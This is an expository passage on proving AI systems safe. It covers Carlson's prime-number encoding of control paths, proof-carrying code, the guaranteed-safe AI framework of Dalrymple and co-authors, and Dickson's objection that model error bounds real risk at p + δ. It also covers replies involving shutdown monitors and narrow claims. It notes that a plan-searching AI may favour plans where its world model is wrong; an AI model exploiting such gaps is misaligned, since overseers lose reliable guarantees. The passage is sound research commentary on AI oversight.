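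One of Carlson's methods turns a robot's control program into arithmetic. Each step in the program gets a prime number, and a course of behaviour gets the product of the primes along its path. In his example, the step "Is task ethical?" has the number 31, and a path that reaches it has the number 2 × 3 × 3 × 31 = 558. Anyone can divide by 31 to confirm that the path includes the ethical test, but the division doesn't show that the test gives the right answer. The product also loses the order of the steps, so a robot that asks permission before acting gets the same number as one that acts first and asks afterwards. Carlson notes this but considers it irrelevant to his test. He also concedes that, in general, nobody can yet state ethical rules precisely enough for the method.

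Another of his suggestions is more solid. The verifier can compare a system's control program with a trusted copy by evaluating polynomials for both at random points, which would almost certainly reveal any difference in what they do. Like the warhead inspection, this shows that one thing matches another, but it doesn't show that the trusted copy is safe.

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 that powerful AI systems could write programs together with proofs that those programs meet human requirements. People would need to trust only a small proof checker, because even a superintelligent system can't prove a false theorem. In 2024 David Dalrymple and co-authors including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell set out a framework with three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the AI system meets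 the specification in the model. The guarantee may limit the probability of harm rather than rule harm out.

Andrew Dickson objected later that year that proofs are about symbols, while the threats people worry about are in the physical world. He argued that the relevant parts of that world, such as human bodies and societies, are too complex to model in enough detail, and that nobody can measure their starting conditions precisely enough. He also argued that sending a proof along with a physical device isn't enough, because the recipient would have to inspect the device again to see whether the proof still applied.

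Dickson's main objection can be put as an inequality. Suppose a proof shows that the probability of disaster is at most p in the model, and the model's predictions are within total variation distance δ of what would really happen. The real probability of disaster is then at most

p + δ.

If p is one in a billion and δ is 1 per cent, the guarantee is about 1 per cent. Reducing δ requires observation, and a great deal of it when the events are rare. Three million trials without an accident are needed for 95 per cent confidence that the accident rate is below one in a million, and the result applies only to conditions like those in the trials. A system that searches for the best plan according to the model may also favour plans for which the model is wrong, so the model's accuracy in ordinary cases can be misleading.

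Supporters reply that a proof can cover a whole family of models, so that it holds if any of them is accurate. They add that monitors can switch the system off when observations differ from the predictions, and that designers can start with narrow claims that require modeling very little of the world. For a machine that makes DNA to order, the claim that it never makes a sequence on a given list is mostly about software, whereas the claim that nothing it makes will ever harm anyone would require a model of human biology and of everyone who might use the machine.

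The two sides disagree mainly about how much safety the narrow claims can provide. Experience with software supports both sides. In 2009 a team in Australia completed a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. The proof assumed, among other things, that the hardware works correctly. In 2018 researchers revealed that many common processors leak secrets through the time their operations take, which the usual mathematical models of a processor left out.
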